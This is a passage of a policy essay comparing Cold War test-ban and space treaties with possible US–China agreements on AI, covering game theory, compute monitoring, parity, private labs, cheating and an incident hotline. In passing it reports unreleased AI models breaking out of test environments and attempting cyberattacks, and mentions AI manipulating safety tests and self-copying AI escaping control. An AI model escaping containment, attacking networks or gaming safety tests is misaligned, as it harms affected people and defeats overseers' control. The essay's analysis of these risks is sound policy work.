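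A bolder conclusion is that rivalry helps bring about agreement. Harding comes close to this when she writes that Kennedy's aim of reaching the Moon "undoubtedly galvanised" policy on space. The conclusion is partly right, because the race to the Moon made a rule on territorial claims urgent, and competition in nuclear testing produced the fallout that turned the public against testing. But rivalry also wrecked the test ban talks in 1960, after the U-2 was shot down, and led Soviet generals to oppose joint spaceflight. To show that rivalry helped on balance, we would need to know whether friendlier powers would have signed sooner, and the decade has no such pair to compare.

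The evidence does support the smaller claim that racing created problems which a treaty could then solve. AI may not have created any such problem that the public can see. Chesterman points out that when Eisenhower spoke about atomic weapons in New York in the 1950s, people were still suffering the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that there is no "comparably visceral evidence" of what AI could do.

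### A short, narrow and early treaty

Harding advises starting small. She calls the Outer Space Treaty's limited nature "a feature and not a flaw", because governments that did not insist on a perfect text had a framework in place before the Moon landing. For this to hold as general advice, small treaties would have to succeed where large ones fail, and then lead to further agreement.

The decade gives good evidence that narrow treaties succeed. Plans that tied a test ban or a space agreement to general disarmament or foreign bases failed for years, but the two sides agreed on a test ban within weeks once they left out underground explosions. The evidence for acting early is more mixed. The Outer Space Treaty came before the first crewed Moon landing, but by the end of 1963, the year of the test ban, the superpowers had set off more than 400 nuclear explosions above ground or under water.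 The Outer Space Treaty was easy to sign because it demanded little, but its scope was fairly broad. It deals with territory, companies and weapons, and covers far more of space than the Americans first proposed.

The evidence that small treaties lead to larger ones is weaker. Harding describes the Outer Space Treaty as a foundation to build on, but governments have concluded no major space treaty since 1979. The test ban ended most of the fallout, which probably weakened the pressure for a ban on all tests. This is also a problem for Scher and colleagues, who suggest introducing their agreement in stages. If an early stage removed the most visible dangers, governments could be less willing to go on to the next.

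### Chesterman's objections to Harding

Harding writes in her book that AI, like space in the middle of the last century, is "a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman calls this an exaggeration, saying that neither was ever truly blank. He is right about space, since the treaty's drafters in 1966 copied heavily from the Antarctic Treaty and from UN resolutions. But this may help Harding's argument more than it hurts it, because negotiators who can borrow agreed wording have less to argue about. Negotiators on AI also have some texts to borrow from, including a General Assembly resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI, although it leaves out military uses.

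Chesterman also thinks Harding depends too much on exceptional leaders. She credits Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against cooperation, which seems inconsistent with her book's call for ordinary citizens to get involved. He sees little hope of similar leadership in Trump's second term. Harding largely agrees about the present. She wrote in 2024 that the United States had "neither the political will nor capacity" to lead in a way that would benefit people worldwide, and she told Khalili that the path a technology takes depends "a huge amount" on who is in charge.

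A larger gap in this account is the Soviet Union. Kennedy was president both when the Soviet government refused a ban on atmospheric tests and when it accepted one, so the important change was in Moscow. Harding gives a better explanation than presidential character in her 2020 essay, where she says that geopolitical motives lie behind every government's technology policy and that people who want cooperation should find and use those motives. The superpowers' shared fear of a West German bomb is a good example of such a motive. For AI, her advice would mean looking for something that Washington and Beijing both want to prevent.

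She has also called for a coalition of middle powers, perhaps Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, so that AI policy does not depend on the US and China alone. The 1966 negotiations lend this some support, since four middle powers objected to the Soviet clause on tracking stations before Moscow dropped it.

Chesterman also objects that space is a curious example of public control, because private interests now drive its exploration and one man, Elon Musk, dominates the American programme. A Belfer Center explainer similarly describes the treaty as written for "an era that no longer exists". Harding had conceded much of this in 2020. She wrote that the treaty's drafters did not expect spaceflight to become so cheap, or companies such as SpaceX to have the resources for it, and that the treaty would probably not last as a framework.

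She may have conceded slightly too much, since Article VI already makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. She replies that failing to foresee every problem does not make a treaty pointless. That seems right about the precedent, since two rivals did agree in 1967, whatever SpaceX did later. It is less reassuring about AI, where private companies are ahead from the start.

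### Trump and Xi in 2026

The American and Chinese presidents met twice in the autumn of 2026. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for AI incidents. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) complains that the meeting itself added no details. He writes that the hotline might amount to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier phoning each other. China had reportedly not clearly agreed to anything more formal.

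Trump had told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. After meeting Xi, he said both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models after one broke out of its testing environment. Prescott accuses both leaders and the industry of choosing "ceremony over action".

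The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say which. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

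Parts of this resemble what happened between 1957 and 1967. The incident channel is like the hotline between Washington and Moscow, though the superpowers established that by signing a memorandum in June 1963, weeks before the test ban. The dialogue is like the Dryden–Blagonravov talks of 1962, but those produced a list of joint projects, which neither summit did.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions comes closest to arms control. In 1963 the superpowers went from public statements about nuclear weapons in orbit to a unanimous UN resolution within a month. If no text follows the Shenzhen understanding, a closer parallel is the testing moratorium of 1958, which rested on separate promises. Prescott thinks even parallel steps by the US and China could reduce the risk, and the moratorium, which held for nearly three years, gives that view some support. But keeping humans involved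 is a much less definite commitment than not exploding bombs.

Other steps are missing from the public accounts of the two summits. In 1958 scientists from both blocs worked out how to police a test ban before their governments negotiated one, and in 1966 each superpower proposed a full draft of the Outer Space Treaty. In a public speech on 2 July 1963, Khrushchev named the places where testing would end. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly named anything in AI that his country would stop doing.

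## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The comparison may break down partly because frontier AI is worth more to both governments than anything the superpowers gave up in the 1960s. Critics also point to differences in verification, parity (rough equality between the rivals), private ownership, the shape of the race and the likelihood of cheating. Most of these differences count against ambitious agreements much more than against modest ones.

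### The value of a lead in AI

Bombs in orbit were poor weapons, and a country that gave up testing in the open air could still test underground. Frontier AI, by contrast, may give one side an advantage large and lasting enough to dominate the other. Even if it doesn't, AI disarmament would mean giving up new science, cures for diseases and immense wealth. According to an article in Lawfare, that loss is reason enough to rule disarmament out.

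People who think a pause is hopeless usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition this way. But Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

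Who is right depends on what a country could gain and lose by racing. Suppose a country racing alone would lose control of its AI with probability *p*, suffering harm *C*, and would otherwise gain an advantage *W*. If mutual restraint is worth zero, racing while the rival holds back is the better choice only when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pC*. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the advantage must be worth more than a ninth of the harm. A government that thinks losing control would cause human extinction should hold back, but one that expects a manageable accident may race.

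Even the first government has reason to hold back only if its rival does too. A country that pauses alone could lose the race and still suffer from an accident its rival causes. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both cooperate and one where neither does. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), think US–China competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

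*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence with more variables: the gap between the two countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and uncertainty about the technology. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concludes that racing is not always the best strategy, but calls it "a separate question" whether the conditions for a pause hold now. Those conditions probably don't hold in Washington. Martin and Kelly's conclusion depends on both governments believing that the danger is large. When the head of Anthropic warned about safety in September 2026, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns, according to Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety*.

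The value of AI makes it hard to agree on limits to its capabilities, but it doesn't prevent a ban on something neither government wants to do. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier understanding like this between the two countries' leaders, which restrained the role of AI. Each side favoured the restraint for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was similar.

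### Monitoring compute

Training an AI model leaves no trace like the debris from above-ground nuclear tests, which other countries could collect outside the testing country. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power supply but cannot show what the chips are computing. A monitor would need records from inside the data centre, and Daley argues that these would also reveal secrets.

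Under one possible agreement, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute. Declared runs could be any size, but undeclared runs above the threshold would be illegal. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would receive limited reports based on these records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if it suspected a violation.

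Suppose China says that a run stayed below the threshold. To check this, the secretariat might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they were and what they were working on. American officials could also learn from the answers how quickly China can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. China would therefore want to disclose less, but that would leave more doubt about its compliance, which American opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access. Better analysis, including by AI, could reveal more cheating but also more secrets from the same records, so Daley thinks it might make agreement harder.

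The superpowers had a similar dispute over inspections in 1963, but they could leave out underground tests and still ban the rest. AI has no category of activity that is as easy to observe from abroad as the tests banned in 1963. The nearest may be the largest training runs. Daley thinks these are visible enough to monitor for now because they need so many chips and so much power, but he does not expect this to last. More efficient algorithms could produce a dangerous model below the threshold for monitoring, and reasoning models can gain abilities by using more compute when they answer questions, without another training run.

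Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a state. He also wants experts from both countries to test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for a complete nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Martin and Kelly are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they say that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and deploy frontier AI.

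Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". He means that negotiators can learn from the Cold War how to design monitoring, but cannot infer from it that the US and China have a reason to agree. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. An AI race that one country could win permanently might offer no such basis. This is a serious objection to the argument from precedent, but it is weaker for the test ban, which the superpowers signed when they were far from equal.

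### Parity

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for détente between the United States and China, based on arms control for AI. He says that the superpowers did not reach such agreements until the 1970s because the Soviets would not discuss limits before they had caught up in strategic forces. China, he argues, needs to talk now "precisely because it is behind", since its weakness leaves it open to a pre-emptive American cyberattack using a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software.

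Ferguson's dating leaves out the treaties of 1963 and 1967, which is reasonable if he means limits on the size of nuclear arsenals, since neither treaty imposed any. But he is inconsistent, because the same paper mentions test ban treaties as part of American policy after the Cuban missile crisis and dates the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to the late 1960s. The test ban also does not fit his explanation. In 1963 the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, but it signed a treaty that probably restricted it more than the United States. Ferguson is right to discount the two treaties as precedents for capping what makes a country powerful, but they show that a weaker rival will sometimes accept a narrower limit.

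Mahmood (2026) goes further than Ferguson in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, arguing that unequal states have never regulated a strategically critical technology in a way that took away the leader's overall advantage or constrained the weaker state's development of it. The test ban is at least a partial counterexample, because it constrained the weaker side. But Mahmood is right that later treaties on warheads usually set identical limits for both sides.

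Equal limits are awkward when one country is ahead. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, and says China produces only about 4 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. He reports that American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China would rather settle early than face a worse deal later. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would agree to remain behind permanently. They think the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

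China's weakness may give it a reason to negotiate, but the United States needs a reason too. Daley points out that a country expecting a decisive lead would not want to give its rival warning. A Lawfare article from March 2025 argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation can preserve the balance of power. If so, widening the American lead before negotiating would make a deal less attractive to the United States, even if it made China more willing.

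Ferguson answers that a lead is dangerous for the United States as well, because China might respond by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He also suggests that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Mythos away from everyone else. They would not need to be equally strong to do this, since the superpowers of 1963 were unequal but shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons away from West Germany.

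### Private companies

Governments ran the space programmes of the 1960s and decided when to test bombs, whereas frontier AI comes from companies that sell it widely. When Harding first proposed the Outer Space Treaty as a model, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms, unlike rockets in the 1960s, were already used throughout business. He thought fixed rules would soon go out of date, so countries would also need a body that could revise them.

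An agreement on frontier AI could focus on a few laboratories rather than every business that uses an algorithm. As China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out, a handful of American and Chinese laboratories carry out most frontier training runs. Some of their leaders want governments to act. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, although they were still competing with one another.

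Governments have had trouble controlling what these companies sell. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Enforcement is harder still because once someone has released or stolen a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can copy them at almost no cost. A limit has to take effect before that happens. Private ownership therefore complicates any agreement that restricts development or release, but it doesn't stop two governments from talking.

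### A race without a finish line

In *Beyond the Space Race*, the former American diplomat Max Scott says the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, spread over years and decades. AI advances continuously and much faster, without a definite end. People disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, which is often described as the goal. Scott also expects AI to affect every part of the economy, whereas he thinks the space race mostly affected telecommunications and aerospace.

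AI's lack of milestones weakens the comparison with the Outer Space Treaty more than the one with the test ban. The coming Moon landing gave the treaty's negotiators something like a deadline. The nuclear arms race had no finish line, but the superpowers still agreed to limit testing. Scott also understates how much was at stake in the space race, since the rockets doubled as missiles.

Negotiators could create milestones of their own. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or becoming better at manipulating safety tests. If they showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. The two countries would still have to agree on how to measure the signs.

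The speed of AI development is a more serious problem than the lack of a finish line. The test ban talks lasted almost five years, on and off, and a nuclear explosion in the air was as easy to recognise at the end as at the beginning. A technical limit on AI could be out of date before negotiators finished it. An agreement that relied on such limits would need frequent revision, though a promise to share information would not. Scott writes that the advantage of getting ahead in AI may be "ephemeral". If so, countries would give up less by holding back, which helps the case for agreement.

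### Cheating

Writing in a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg say that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. Their precedents are German violations of the Versailles Treaty and what they call the Soviet Union's "extremely poor track record" on arms control.

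The treaties of the 1960s don't fit this account well, because the Soviet Union largely kept to them. But it had little to gain by cheating. A secret AI training run might be harder to detect than a nuclear test in the atmosphere and more valuable than a nuclear weapon in orbit.

Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible. They note that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) This is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model, but a weaker one against verifying limits on training, which needs large numbers of chips and a lot of power.

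Others think an agreement could work without trust. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would start from disasters that neither government wants, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better strategy. But her plan to slow or pause development would still face the monitoring problems Daley describes.

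More modest proposals avoid those problems by asking for no limits. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that cooperation on safety would serve American security even if the United States did not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) says success would mean that each side understood what the other fears about AI and is doing about it. She wants these talks kept separate from the rest of the two countries' economic contest.

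### An incident channel and a compute cap

Much depends on what the countries are trying to agree on. One possible agreement is a shared incident channel, through which each government would promptly tell the other when an AI system escaped control or did something that looked like an attack. Another is a cap on training compute, under which neither country would allow anyone to train a model using more than a fixed number of operations.

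| Difference from the 1960s | Incident channel | Cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of AI | Costs little, though a report may reveal what a model can do | Restricts a source of economic and military power |
| Verification | Needs no inspectors, but a government can stay silent | Needs records from inside data centres |
| Parity | Can work between unequal countries | An equal cap costs the leader more |
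| Private companies | Must report incidents to their governments | Must accept monitoring of their most valuable work |
| Shape of the race | Needs a shared definition of an incident | Needs regular revision as algorithms improve |
| Trust | Each side must find the other's reports believable | Each side must expect to catch cheating in time |

None of the six differences rules out a channel for reporting AI incidents. In 2026 several unreleased American models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. If such a model attacked a Chinese network, a quick message from Washington could help Beijing tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In Lewis and colleagues' article, Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis expects a working group, hotline or framework for talks at best, because the two governments define risk differently and Beijing's main concern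 is protecting the Party. His colleague Emily Otto sees common ground in the fear of losing control of AI. That fear may be enough for the two governments to set up a channel, but the channel would not oblige either country to stop building anything.

All six differences make a compute cap harder. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a cap signed by China and the NATO countries run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. AI would still progress under the cap, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

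Finke assumes that governments could not shut down each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak safeguard if a government might gain a decisive lead by cheating. He also assumes that the signatories consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. If both governments came to believe that, they would find restraint more attractive, but each would still need to know that the other was holding back.

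Brookings recommends starting with regular information-sharing and adding red lines and limits on releasing models only after confidence-building has restored some minimum of trust. The superpowers also agreed on their hotline first, but only a few weeks before they signed the test ban. Khrushchev had other reasons for accepting the ban, so a successful channel for AI incidents would not necessarily lead to a cap on AI.
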